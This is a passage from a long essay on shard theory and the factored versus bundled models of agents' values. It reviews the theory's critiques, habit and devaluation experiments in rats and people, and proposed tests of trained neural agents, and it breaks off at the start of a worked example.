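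This argument depends on reward strengthening the particular computations that preceded it. Turner later withdrew that as a general claim about policy-gradient training, which leaves a gap in the argument for artificial networks. For brains, the claim remains an assumption. Pope and Turner also allow that some shards form around pleasure itself. In a discussion under an appraisal of the theory by the AI researcher Lawrence Chan, writing as LawrenceC, Turner estimated a roughly 60 percent chance that trained agents come to care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake. He thought people do too, though he said he was fairly confused about the human case. He gave a 2 to 5 percent chance that agents would make decisions mainly on the basis of something closely tied to reward.

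### What counts as a shard

Pope and Turner define a shard as the "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". The definition groups computations by their history rather than their purpose. The juice shard contains every computation that sugar rewards from juice have built, including the early grabbing reflex and the later rule for turning around. Pope and Turner call these components subshards.

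Because of this, the parts of one shard can favor different plans. Rewards from time spent with family may give a person one subshard that favors plans in which the family is happy and another that favors plans in which their mother is proud of them. The two could conflict if the person is offered a prestigious job abroad. According to Pope and Turner, most shards are mixed in this way, so the name "family shard" identifies where the influences came from but not which future they favor.

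Pope and Turner think shards lack world models and mental workspaces of their own, so they reject the picture of shards as small people arguing inside a head. Some shards are sophisticated enough to use the person's world model to steer towards a distant result, or even to take account of the person's other shards. But Pope and Turner estimate that most shards optimize only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does.

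In shard theory, values also differ from a utility function. A utility function grades results the same way in every context, whereas a value pushes for or against particular options when something activates it. The difference is clearest with options that never come to mind. According to LawrenceC's appraisal, if recalling the taste of juice has led the baby to choose juice in the past, the juice shard will learn to prompt that memory at useful moments. But if the shard has never tried drawing the planner's attention to a pouch, we should not expect it to do so just because it would work. An agent that compared every plan using a utility function would not overlook that option.

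The distinction also explains how people can want to change their own values. Someone with a fear of spiders is strongly influenced to avoid them, but may want to lose that fear. A single u does not easily describe this, although a defender of the factored model could treat the fear as an obstacle to the goal instead of part of it. On shard theory, the fear is one value among many, and other shards can lead the person to seek therapy. Udell describes a student who turns down a top law school, despite the money, because she dislikes her egotistical streak and expects that life there would feed it.

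### A world model that all shards share

In the detailed version of shard theory, knowledge and motives come from different learning processes. A person learns a world model through prediction, and reward builds the shards that use it. If a baby learns from playing with a cupboard that handles open doors, the shard that seeks juice can use this knowledge the same afternoon, even though juice has never reinforced it. Summaries of the theory often obscure this separation by presenting a person as a collection of situation-triggered heuristics.

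A person with mature shards should therefore cope well when someone shuts the kitchen door, because their world model includes the route by the balcony and whichever shard is active can steer the person towards it. The heuristics remain bundled with their motives, including rules about when to think of juice, which kinds of plan to consider and how strongly to favour them. Removing a motive would also remove these heuristics but leave the person's knowledge of doors and balconies intact.

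Even knowledge depends partly on reward. Pope and Turner suggest that an inborn face detector might reward a baby for looking at faces, so that its predictive learning concentrates on people. The baby's world model would then be richer in some areas than in others because of what it found rewarding.

Shards might also share less knowledge than Pope and Turner suppose. They describe their view that even advanced shards lack private world models as a guess. Udell treats the sharing as a matter of degree. Shards that use the same feature detectors, the circuits that recognize things like lollipops, have one world model between them. A shard with its own detectors also has its own way of categorizing the world, which affects behavior only when that shard is active. Some psychological evidence supports the second possibility, since people who are upset find it easier to remember bad things about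 their lives. Shadlen and Shohamy have proposed that people choose between an apple and a chocolate bar by retrieving memories of how each tasted and how they felt afterwards. Such a memory contains both knowledge and motive. If much of human choice works this way, people's knowledge and motives are more closely bound together than shard theory implies.

### Does the theory predict human behavior?

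Pope and Turner use the theory to explain several familiar facts about people. They usually say it "retrodicts" these facts, meaning that someone who had accepted the theory beforehand could have expected them. This is weaker support than a successful prediction, because Pope and Turner already knew the facts when they worked out the explanations.

Pope and Turner begin with Peter Singer's thought experiment about a passer-by who can save a drowning child by ruining a pair of shoes. They assume that most people would save the child, but that few give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. They suggest that an inborn circuit detects smiles and rewards them. People would then get most of their rewards for helping children face to face, so the resulting shard would be most active when a child is in front of them. They explain in a similar way why people won't pay a thousand times as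 much to protect a thousand times as many children. The shard formed through encounters with one person at a time, which didn't train it to respond in proportion to the number of people.

The explanation is plausible, but others fit just as well. A passer-by can be surer of the result than a donor, and may be the only person able to help. Natural selection might also have favored concern for those nearby. And since nobody has a full list of the brain's inborn rewards, it is always possible to suppose one that would produce the behavior. A better test would compare people with different histories. If shard theory is right, someone who grew up helping distant people and seeing their gratitude over video calls should show a smaller gap between their willingness to help people nearby and people far away.

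Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments offer more detailed data. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly dangerous electric shocks. In the best-known version, 65 percent continued to the highest voltage. That fell to 40 percent when the victim sat in the same room, and to about 20 percent when the experimenter gave the orders by telephone. Pope and Turner suggest that parents and teachers reward children for obeying, which builds shards that an authority figure and an official-looking procedure later activate. On this account, an experimenter on the telephone is a weaker cue, and a victim in the room activates shards that oppose hurting people.

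Here too the results came decades before the theory, and Pope and Turner say that they could not have predicted the obedience rate. One would also expect changes in the same direction from a factored agent that dislikes both hurting people and defying someone to their face, because defying someone over the telephone is less awkward. The theory would have stronger support if a study kept the laboratory the same and found that volunteers' childhood experience of obeying predicted how far they went. Even such a study might not give a clear result, because obedience may be partly inborn. In the discussion under LawrenceC's appraisal, the researcher Steven Byrnes, whose account of learning in the brain Pope and Turner draw on, suspects that some simple inborn reactions contribute to human status hierarchies, though he isn't sure what they are.

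Shard theory's best example is the shopper who avoids the sweets aisle. An agent with a fixed u for sweets, health and leisure would decide whether to buy sweets, and would have no reason to avoid walking past them. On shard theory, the sight of sweets activates the sweet shard most strongly. Shards that can plan ahead foresee this and choose a route that avoids activating it. Udell gives a similar account of people who alternate between avoiding bars and binge drinking.

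This case counts against the simplest factored model, in which one constant goal governs everything, but it is compatible with a mixed model, in which an agent has both a planner with a stable goal and some triggered impulses that the planner works around. The explanation also came after the fact, but it leads to a testable prediction. People should be most tempted by sweets that resemble the ones that rewarded them before, so a shopper abroad should find sweets in unfamiliar packaging easier to resist.

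Pope and Turner explain another inconsistency less well. Many people prefer $500 today to $505 tomorrow but would rather have $505 in 366 days than $500 in 365. This is unsurprising if short-term and long-term opportunities activate different shards. But a full explanation would also have to cover why they do, and Pope and Turner acknowledge that they don't have a satisfying answer.

Defenders of shard theory invent a false claim to show that the theory can't explain everything: people become timid and easier to sell to when surrounded by tall sunflowers. Most people have had pleasant experiences with sunflowers, and none that would reward timidity, so no such shard should exist. A reader objected that sunflowers might remind people of calm, natural places, and that the theory could have accommodated the claim if it had been true. The defenders replied that calm memories still don't explain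 timidity. That seems right, but the example remains weak evidence because everyone already knew the claim was false. The defenders also concede that people with suitable histories could have many different arrangements of shards, so the theory doesn't rule out large classes of values. They suggest testing its assumptions instead, for example by checking whether evolved, specialized modules explain more of the brain than learning does.

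Pope and Turner report one result that seems to contradict their explanation of the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to persist with a course of action because of what one has already put into it. The result comes from one condition in the fourth experiment of a study of the fallacy in pigeons, which they found after proposing their explanation. They respond that there is so much research on biases, and it is so varied, that probably no theory fits all of it, and that they may have analyzed the experiment wrongly. Both may be true, but a supporter of almost any theory could say the same about an awkward result. Without a rule for calculating how strongly a history activates a shard, it is hard to say how much the pigeon result counts against the theory.

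### Genes and brain structure

Critics have pointed to evidence that human values are partly heritable. Studies of twins attribute about half of the differences in people's personality traits to genes, and political attitudes are heritable too. This seems hard to reconcile with shard theory's claim that genes supply only simple rewards and a way of learning.

The reply is that a trait can be heritable without the genome specifying it directly. Mathematical ability runs in families, yet evolution had little opportunity to build circuits for mathematics. Genes might affect how quickly certain brain regions learn, or how their neurons are first connected. This is a good answer to the claim that heritable values must be hard-coded. But if two people can have the same experiences and form different political views because their brains learn differently, knowing someone's history of rewards is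 not enough to predict their values.

Twin research also suggests that as people age, genes account for less of the variation in personality and experience for more. This doesn't clearly support shard theory, because "experience" in these studies covers everything that neither genes nor a shared home explains, including an infection in infancy or a misread question on the personality test as well as rewards.

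Some inborn behavior is a more direct problem for shard theory. An animal that has never had young can start grooming and caring for them as soon as they are born, after the hormonal changes of pregnancy. Rats deprived of salt are drawn to signals of extremely salty water. Hard-wired drives explain both observations more easily than a history of reward does. Byrnes's account of disgust suggests a compromise, in which learned associations feed into a hard-wired system that also responds directly to tastes and smells. Some of this is compatible with shard theory, which already includes inborn rewards and reflexes, but each inborn mechanism added to the theory leaves less for learning to explain.

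A related objection is that brain structure matters more than shard theory allows. One critic imagines a human body with a dog's brain, which would presumably never learn to argue persuasively and so never come to value it. This is consistent with shard theory, because a dog's brain would supply different rewards, such as a liking for different foods, and its limited abilities would lead to different experiences. The theory implies that brain structure affects values through these rewards and experiences, so deafness should have much the same effect on a person's values whether it results from damage to the ear or to the brain.

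The objection is stronger for deliberate control. A student can decide to concentrate on a dull lecture even though nothing in the room activates much interest in it. Corbetta and Shulman proposed in 2002 that one brain network directs attention according to a person's goals and another responds to whatever stands out. Critics of shard theory argue that people choose some goals explicitly, through a process quite different from the competition among learned impulses. Pope and Turner allow for reflective shards that plan, but they don't explain how someone can act at once on a goal they have just heard described. People's ability to do this is also some of the best evidence that they are partly factored.

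Udell notes that people get better with age at working out which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any new punishment. This is a puzzle for shard theory, in which old, simple circuits assign credit without access to an adult's improved understanding. Udell suggests that shards might influence what the brain rehearses and learns from, but admits that the theory has no good account of this.

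### Originality and precision

Critics often complain that the true parts of shard theory were already known. They cite work on predictive processing and on minds made of many agents, and say that the new vocabulary makes this work harder to find. In the discussion under Lawrence Chan's appraisal, Kaj Sotala pointed out that he had earlier described subsystems that send competing bids to a selection mechanism, some planning towards goals and others repeating strategies that had worked before. Chan agreed that the overlap was large and that he should have reviewed Sotala's work. The economist Douglas Bernheim had also argued that people often construct their preferences when they have to choose, with weights that depend on the context.

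Biologists have described bidding in lampreys, an ancient group of jawless fish. In Stephan Guyenet's account in *The Hungry Brain*, one region of the lamprey's brain handles tracking prey, another fleeing predators and another attaching to rocks. Each region gathers the information that determines how strongly it bids, and the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, lets the strongest bidder control the muscles and carry out its behavior. As he describes it, the lamprey is a purer example of the bundled model than Pope and Turner's baby, because the same region holds both the motive and the skill.

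Because shard theory overlaps with older theories, findings that bids compete in the brain, or that preferences vary with context, support those theories just as much. Turner responded to Bernheim's work that shard theory offers a hypothesis about where context-sensitive preferences come from. Its most distinctive claim does seem to be that a few crude rewards, acting on a brain that learns by prediction, are enough to create the whole variety of human values, and that the situations in which the rewards arrived determine when each value is active.

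Researchers would need a more exact version of this claim to test it. Pope and Turner's definition does not specify how similar two rewards must be to contribute to the same shard, or which computations in a network belong to a shard. One critic compared the theory with AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that uses a neural network to evaluate positions. The network's evaluations already depend heavily on context, so calling its parts shards might add no new predictions. Turner has rejected the related charge that shard theory merely restates the common view of neural networks as sets of heuristics. In his view, that phrase suggests shallow statistical rules, whereas shard theory describes how heuristics interlock and gradually build up intelligence.

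Turner agreed that the theory needed more precision. He later said he had burned out before getting beyond the introductory material, partly because readers kept telling him everyone already knew it. He also thought it was more important to check whether real systems develop several situational shards at all than to add more theory. He turned to experiments, beginning with a maze-solving network. This work led to a more testable version of the theory. It holds that a trained agent will have several goals that depend on context, that its past rewards predict which goal a situation will activate, and that each goal consists of small circuits that researchers can manipulate separately.

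*Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, a proposal from August 2025, tries to make the original definition computable. It replaces "reinforcement events" with the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a network's parameters, and counts two changes as similar if they fall into the same cluster. It suggests finding the clusters by training a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct each item in a dataset by adding together a few recurring patterns. Each recurring pattern of parameter change would be a shard.

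The main obstacle is that a large model has so many parameters. Storing enough updates would take enormous amounts of memory, and the autoencoder might be too big to train. There may also be no small set of patterns to find. The proposal cites as some encouragement a 2025 finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a language model's parameters. But even a successful search would yield groups of updates that tend to occur together, and some of these might improve a general skill, such as arithmetic, without favoring any outcome. Researchers would still have to alter each pattern and see whether this changed the model's aims, its abilities, or both.

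## Habits: telling a triggered response from a wanted outcome

Psychologists use experiments to test whether an animal is acting to get an outcome or merely responding to a cue. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) illustrate the difference with a professor who heads for the door he has used for years, even though he knows builders recently closed it. When he notices his mistake, he turns towards an open door. Walking to the old door is a habit, a response that a cue triggers whether or not the person still wants its outcome. Turning towards the open door is a goal-directed action, which depends on knowing what the action will lead to and wanting that result.

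A triggered response can look identical to an action taken for a wanted outcome. A hungry rat may press a lever that delivers food because it expects the food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever triggers pressing.

### Two tests

Goal-directed action needs a belief about what the action leads to and a desire for that result, and psychologists have a test for each. Outcome devaluation tests the desire. The experimenter makes the food unwanted, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after eating, and then checks whether the rat presses the lever less. In the factored model, this changes the utility u but not the world model T.

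Contingency degradation tests the belief. The food remains as attractive as before, but the experimenter also starts delivering it when the rat does nothing. A common measure of the link between pressing and food is

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

Suppose a rat gets a pellet with probability 0.1 in each second in which it presses a lever, and never otherwise. Pressing then raises its chance of food by 0.1, so ΔP is 0.1. If the experimenter also gives free pellets with probability 0.1 in each second without a press, ΔP falls to zero and pressing is wasted effort. A rat that presses to get food should then slow down, but if the lever merely triggers pressing, the rat should keep going.

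This second test is harder to interpret because free pellets keep arriving during the test. A rat with no idea what pressing does could still come to favor whatever it is doing when free food arrives, such as sniffing the food tray. Devaluation is easier to interpret, and researchers use it more.

### Rats that turn against their food

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) gave hungry rats two kinds of food, one earned by pressing a lever and the other free. Adams and Dickinson then taught one group to dislike the food it had earned and a control group to dislike the free food. When the rats were given the lever again, but no food, those that disliked the earned food pressed less than the controls.

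Both groups had learned to dislike a food, so a general effect of illness can't explain the difference. Later tests, in which pressing earned food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats must have learned which food they got by pressing.

Food must be withheld during the test because a pellet after each press would let the rats taste the now revolting food and learn to stop, which would weaken even a pure habit. Without pellets, a rat can respond to the devaluation only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now unpleasant. Rats in both groups gradually stop pressing when no food comes, so the evidence is the difference in how much the two groups press.

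*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) shows that delivering a reward during a test can hide a difference in how devaluing that reward affects two actions. The experimenters trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After a session in which this sequence earned sugar water, eight rats immediately received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, in a test without sugar, the rats with the immediate injection did less of the second action but just as much of the first. When the experimenters later delivered sugar again, these rats soon cut down on both actions. From this later test alone, the experimenters would have concluded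 that devaluation affected both actions alike.

Adams reported in 1982 that practice can remove the effect of devaluation. He compared rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses with rats that had made 500. After devaluation, the rats with less training pressed less than their controls, but the rats with more training pressed about as much as theirs. The usual interpretation is that a goal-directed action had become a habit. If so, training can change whether an agent's behavior depends on a wanted outcome, even though the behavior looks the same.

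In 1985, Dickinson proposed that habits develop when an animal no longer experiences a connection between how much it responds and how much reward it gets, so the amount of practice may not itself be the cause. A well-trained rat presses at a steady rate, so it rarely finds out what would happen if it stopped. Some reward schedules also weaken the connection from the start. If a pellet becomes available about once a minute and the next press collects it, pressing faster earns almost nothing extra, whereas if every twentieth press earns a pellet, pressing twice as fast earns twice as much food. Rats on the once-a-minute kind of schedule become insensitive to devaluation sooner.

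Dickinson's proposal might also explain why the overtraining effect does not always appear. In *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported that their rats still responded to devaluation after long practice. Having several options may help to preserve this sensitivity, because choosing between actions regularly reminds an agent that they have different results. Klossek and colleagues tested this in 2011 with preschool children, who learned two actions that each played a different video clip. During training, some children could choose between the actions, while others had only one available at a time but practiced each action the same amount. Once the children had grown tired of one clip, those who had been able to choose favored the action that produced the other clip, while the rest performed both actions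 equally often.

### Stored values, planning and repetition

Daw, Niv and Dayan offered a computational explanation in 2005, proposing that the brain has two ways of evaluating an action. It can plan, using a world model to predict the outcome and then checking how good that outcome is now. Or it can look up a stored value, a running summary of how well the action has turned out in the past. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the first method model-based and the second model-free.

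Suppose a pellet is worth 10 to a hungry rat and exploring the cage is worth 2. The stored value Q of pressing changes after each press according to

Q ← Q + 0.1 · (r − Q)

where r is the value of what the press brought. After 50 rewarded presses, Q is very close to 10. The experimenter then makes the rat ill, which lowers the value of a pellet to −5. A planning rat predicts that pressing will produce a pellet, sees that −5 is worse than 2, and explores instead without making a single press. A rat that relies on the stored value still has Q = 10 and presses. If no food comes, Q falls below 2 only after 16 presses. If unpleasant pellets come, it falls below 2 after eight, so this rat would also soon appear to care about the outcome.

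According to Daw and colleagues, the brain uses whichever method currently gives the more certain estimate. Early in training it relies mostly on planning, which makes better use of limited experience. Stored values become reliable with practice, while planning always involves laborious calculations that can introduce errors, so the brain gradually comes to rely on stored values instead. This explains the overtraining effect. It also suggests why a task with several actions and rewards should produce habits more slowly, since the rat gets less practice with each combination.

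In *Habits without values* (2019), Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig propose that habits contain no record of reward at all. Each time an agent performs an action in a situation, the action's habit strength H grows:

H ← H + 0.01 · (1 − H)

The step size of 0.01 is only illustrative. Starting from zero, H reaches 0.63 after 100 presses and 0.99 after 500. In a simplified version of the theory, the total pull towards pressing is the planner's value plus 10 times H. If the pellets are worth −5, the total is about 1.3 after 100 presses, which is less than the value of 2 for exploring, so the rat stops. After 500 presses the total is about 4.9, so the rat keeps pressing. In this theory, reward creates a habit only indirectly, by giving the planner a reason to repeat the action.

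The theories have different implications for the bundled model. A stored value can count as a simple motive, because it records how rewarding an action has been and favors the action accordingly. A habit formed by repetition alone has a trigger and a skill but no motive. If Miller and colleagues are right, an overtrained rat shows that a skill can operate without a motive, rather than that motives and skills are bundled together. An experimenter could compare the theories by having animals repeat an action many times for little reward. The repetition theory predicts that a strong habit would still form, even though the action's stored value would stay low.

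*Habits as action sequences* (Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine, 2014) proposes a mixed model in which an agent chooses a goal and then carries out a learned sequence of actions. This is less flexible than deliberating at each step, because the sequence runs as a unit. The professor chooses to go to his office because he wants to be there, and this starts a familiar walk that ends at the wrong door. His aim and his ability to plan are intact, but he uses them only at the start of the walk.

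### Stale popcorn

The best-known evidence of habits overriding people's wishes comes from *The Pull of the Past* (Neal, Wood and colleagues, 2011). The researchers gave 98 people at a campus cinema a box of popcorn that was either an hour or seven days old, and showed them 15 minutes of film trailers. Another 60 people ate fresh or stale popcorn in a meeting room while watching music videos. Everyone rated how often they usually ate popcorn at the cinema, as a measure of habit strength.

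In a second study, 89 people watched trailers in the cinema while holding popcorn boxes with a handle that kept one hand occupied, so some had to eat with their usual hand and others with the opposite one. The table gives the estimated difference between how much fresh and stale popcorn they ate, in percentage points of the box. A strong habit means a habit strength one standard deviation above the average.

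| Setting | Weak habit | Moderate habit | Strong habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Meeting room | 11 | 17 | 23 |
| Cinema, usual hand | 12 | 1 | −9 |
| Cinema, other hand | 0 | 6 | 13 |

In the cinema, people with strong habits ate about 63 percent of their popcorn whether it was fresh or stale, though they liked stale popcorn no more than people without strong habits did. They ate much less stale popcorn in the meeting room, and seemed to do the same when they had to use their other hand. Neal and colleagues conclude that the cinema triggered eating directly, and that an unfamiliar room or an awkward movement let people act on their preferences instead.

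This evidence is suggestive but not clear-cut. The 10-point difference among habitual eaters in the cinema was not statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that freshness had no effect on them. Their 13-point difference when using the other hand also narrowly missed significance (p = 0.063), so the case depends mainly on the overall pattern. In both studies, a test of whether habit strength and setting jointly changed the effect of freshness gave a significant result, with p-values of 0.043 and 0.029. These rose to 0.07 and 0.13 when the analysis also accounted for how much people liked their popcorn, although Neal and colleagues note that the second analysis had little statistical power. The experimenters also did not create the habits, so regular popcorn eaters may differ from other people in ways that the survey missed.

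The popcorn study also differs from the rat experiments because the participants tasted the stale food throughout. Their persistence is therefore more striking, and it fits a habit based on repetition better than one based on a stored value, which should have fallen after a few unpleasant mouthfuls. But someone who enjoys chewing something during a film may still find mildly unpleasant popcorn worth eating, in which case the behavior would still serve a goal.

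### Trying to create habits in people

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training a new habit in the laboratory. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for sweet or salty snacks. The participants then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training cut down on pressing for that snack, but those with three days cut down less. This appeared to be a human version of the overtraining effect.

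de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then reported five failures to produce such an effect. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to either wrist. Some had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Students reduced their responses to the signal for that wrist by an average of 74 percentage points, against 2 for the wrist that could still receive shocks. The longer training didn't make them significantly less selective. A similar experiment used unpleasant noises and up to 96 practice trials per signal, again without clear evidence that more practice produced stronger habits.

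In another experiment, 43 people learned which key earned a coin when a particular symbol appeared, practicing some symbols 32 times and others 160 times. The experimenters then announced a stock market crash and showed which coins would now subtract points. Although people had only a second to respond to each symbol, they mostly withheld responses that would earn those coins, and extra practice made no detectable difference. This is good evidence that people's values are partly separable from their skills, because an instruction about the coins' value immediately changed which learned responses they used.

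The remaining two experiments closely copied Tricomi's. In one, with 64 people, those who trained for three days made an average of 8,642 key presses, compared with 1,897 for those who trained for one day, but both groups cut back on the unwanted snack to a similar extent. The other, with 51 people, also showed no effect of training.

Four laboratories later collaborated on a larger replication with more than 300 people. Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*, found that people at every site responded to devaluation, and that the amount of training made no significant difference at any site. People who reported low levels of stress-related emotion did seem to become more habitual with practice, while those who reported high levels seemed habitual from the start. That could explain the mixed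 results, but it needs a separate test because the pattern came from an exploratory analysis.

De Wit and colleagues point out that people could fail a devaluation test because of a strong habit or weak goal-directed control, and that a single test does not distinguish between them. *Kicking the habit* (2018) raises another doubt about some of de Wit's earlier studies. Researchers using other tests found that people knew enough about the outcomes that this knowledge could have controlled their seemingly habitual responses.

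A few days in a laboratory may also be too short to form the kind of habit that years of cinema visits could produce. Linnebank, Kindt and de Wit (2018), in *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control in experimental and real-life settings*, tried a more natural method. They gave people a cover for their house key and, after several weeks, swapped it for one they already knew from a different key. Someone with a habit should then tend to reach for the wrong key at their front door. With this method, researchers can control when the habit begins, as in a laboratory, while letting it develop through daily use.

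The laboratory failures weaken the claim that repetition reliably turns goal-directed actions into habits, though they don't show that people lack habits. Anyone who uses habits as a model for trained agents in general should therefore be careful about assuming that more training makes behavior more automatic.

### A rat must taste the food again

Rats that pass the devaluation test look like factored agents because they know what pressing the lever leads to, and they press less when that outcome becomes worse.

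A rat that learned to press a lever while hungry doesn't automatically press less when it is less hungry. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues confirmed this earlier finding in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995). In a test without food, less hungry rats pressed about as much as hungry ones, unless they had previously eaten the pellets while they weren't hungry. Balleine had also found in 1992 that changes in a rat's bodily state didn't directly affect its lever pressing unless it had such experience.

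Dickinson and Balleine call this process incentive learning. A rat learns how much a food is worth in a particular bodily state by eating it in that state. Until then, it keeps using the value it learned before. The same applies to illness. In experiments that Balleine and colleagues summarize, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session and then received an injection that made them ill. In a later test, they pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar water again before it. On this account, the illness makes sugar water taste revolting, but the rat learns this only when it next drinks some.

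At least some of the apparent inflexibility of overtrained rats also came from incentive learning, because their old valuation of the pellets needed more evidence to change. Eating pellets while full at first seemed not to affect their pressing, which might suggest that it had become a habit. Further experiments attributed the lack of effect to how often the rats had eaten pellets while hungry, not how often they had pressed. After more meals of pellets while full, they did press less.

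Some results seem to contradict the theory. Rescorla trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then paired one of the foods with illness once. The rats then performed the action that had earned that food less often, even though they had not tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues attribute this to how close the action was to the food. In their earlier apparatus, rats had to push open a panel after pressing the lever, and devaluing the food immediately reduced panel pushing but not lever pressing. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain was the last action before the food.

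The experiment therefore used two actions in sequence. Half the rats pulled the chain first and half pressed the lever first, so the drop in the second action could not depend on which movement was easier. In a second experiment, all the rats became ill and half then tasted the sugar again. Tasting it again reduced the earlier action but had no further effect on the later one.

*Motivational control of goal-directed action* (Dickinson and Balleine, 1994) proposes that hunger and thirst affect behavior in two ways. In the first, a Pavlovian process, cues that signal food influence an animal according to its present bodily state, even if it has never eaten that food in that state. The second, incentive learning, determines how much the animal values the food as the outcome of an action.

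### What this means for the factored model

Incentive learning supports the factored model in one respect. When a rat tastes the sugar again and then presses less, it has changed how much it values the sugar without more practice at the lever. It can apply the new value to an action it learned earlier, as we would expect if goals and skills are independent.

But the value a rat places on food depends on its bodily state, and it has to learn the value for each state through experience, so its goal is not the fixed u of the simplest factored model. An observer who knew only that the rat pressed for food and was now full would wrongly predict that it would stop pressing. The observer would also need to know what the rat had eaten and how hungry it had been at the time.

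A defender of the factored model could reply that the rat has a constant goal, such as pleasant tastes, and simply does not know what will taste pleasant. Eating pellets while full would then update its world model and leave its goal unchanged. This explanation fits the lever results equally well. It resembles the ambiguity between goals and planners, because the observer can move information from u to T without changing any prediction.

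The two-action experiment is harder to explain this way. The first action was useful only because it allowed the second to produce sugar, so if the rat used a single valuation of sugar for both, it should have lost interest in both at once. Instead, it performed the second action less and kept performing the first. A defender can attribute the first action to a planner with an outdated valuation and the drop in the second to a direct Pavlovian response, but this is already a mixed model, in which a planner shares control with responses that have their own sources of motivation.

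### Habits and shards

Many descriptions of the bundled model use habits as examples, but habits and shards can differ greatly in how they respond when an outcome changes. A habit stays the same, whereas a shard may steer the agent toward a particular outcome. The baby's early grabbing reflex is close to a habit, unlike its later behavior of turning around to get juice it can't see.

The devaluation test therefore can't distinguish a sophisticated shard from the goal of a factored agent. An animal might stop pressing because it has one overall goal that the food no longer serves, or because a shard that used to favor the food has weakened. If the animal keeps pressing after the food is devalued, that isn't clear evidence for shards either, since a habit formed by repetition has no motive of its own.

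Incentive learning fits some parts of shard theory well. If juice has made the baby ill but the baby hasn't tasted any since, the juice shard should keep steering the baby toward juice until the first unpleasant sip weakens the shard. The rats at the lever similarly kept working for sugar that they would have found revolting.

The rats' behavior after the sip is harder for shard theory to explain. They had no lever to press when they tasted the sugar again, yet they later pressed less. If rewards and punishments only affect the thoughts and actions that came just before them, the bad taste should have discouraged drinking and left pressing unchanged. Shard theory can explain the result if pressing depends on how much the rats value sugar and the sip changed that too. But then several skills can depend on the same motive, and changing it in one situation redirects all of them, much as the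 factored model predicts.

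## Where the two models predict different behavior

Besides devaluing an outcome, an experimenter can change an agent's circumstances by moving or removing a cue, building a wall, or asking the agent for something new. The predictions of the factored and bundled models differ much more for some of these changes than for others.

A hypothetical neural network that controls a simulated mouse illustrates the difference. The mouse was trained in mazes where the cheese always lay on a blue tile near the top-right corner, so the cheese, the tile and the corner were all correlated with reward. A factored mouse has a world model, a planner and the goal of reaching the cheese. A bundled mouse has rules such as "when a blue tile is in view, move towards it" and "at a junction, bear up and right". A mixed mouse has a planner with a stable goal, but triggered responses sometimes override the planner.

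| Change | Factored model | Bundled model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blue tile is no longer under the cheese | Heads for the cheese, or for the tile if that was its real goal | Heads for whichever cue is stronger where it stands | Heads for the cheese, but strays when it passes the tile |
| The blue tile is gone | Still fetches cheese it knows about | Doesn't start, or follows another cue | Starts less reliably, then fetches competently |
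| The cheese becomes unpleasant | Stops in every maze once it knows | Continues until bad experiences weaken each heuristic | Stops in unfamiliar mazes, continues in well-practiced ones |
| A new wall blocks the usual path | Takes the best remaining route, or gives up if that is too long | Pushes at the wall or wanders | Manages short detours but abandons long ones |
| The cheese is one way and the corner the other | Ranks them the same way everywhere, allowing for the cost of getting there | Chooses according to how strongly each cue stands out | Chooses consistently unless the options are close in value |
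| Someone asks for an acorn instead | Uses its existing skills at once | Keeps fetching cheese until retrained | Fetches acorns, with lapses in familiar places |

The bundled mouse's heuristics in this table don't share a world model. Mature shards do, so they would get around a new wall as well as any planner, but they would still behave differently from a factored agent when two cues conflict.

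All these predictions assume that the mouse has noticed the change. If a factored mouse recognized cheese only by its blue tile, it would do no better without the tile than a bundled mouse. To check for this, the experimenter could let the mouse find cheese on a bare floor and then return the mouse to the start. A factored mouse with a memory should go straight back to the cheese, whereas a bundled mouse would still lack the blue tile that triggers its heuristic.

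Moving the tile away from the cheese has the same weakness as putting a red cushion in the robot's hall, because a planner whose goal is blue tiles would also go to the tile. It helps to put a wall in front of the tile as well. A mouse with that goal will walk around the wall, while a mouse that merely approaches blue things will press against it.

Assigning a new goal is the most direct test. *EVOKE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it with a formula much like the factored model's, in which an action has the same effects under every goal and only its worth changes. The paper's example is a software agent on a shop's checkout page, which should place the order if its goal is to buy now and go back to the cart if its goal is to change the selection. A rule that depends only on the page must give the same action both times, so it will be wrong for one of the goals.

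The test used 812 pairs of cases from text-based household games that the agents had not seen in training. Both cases in a pair had the same situation, history and available actions, but their goals required different actions. A language model trained on successful demonstrations chose correctly under both goals in 19.5 percent of pairs, and more than half of its errors were actions that were right for the other goal. Random choice would succeed in 0.3 percent of pairs, and an agent that ignored the goal would never succeed, because it would choose the same action both times. The result therefore fits the mixed column best.

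Even success on such pairs would not prove that an agent has a goal slot, because an instruction is also a cue, and training could have built a separate heuristic for each instruction. The clearest evidence would come from testing the agent on a familiar instruction in a familiar situation, where the two never occurred together in training.

### A worked example: a pull and a plan

The other changes are harder to interpret because a planner and a set of triggered responses can produce very similar records. An example with two invented mice shows how this happens and how an experimenter could tell the two mice apart.

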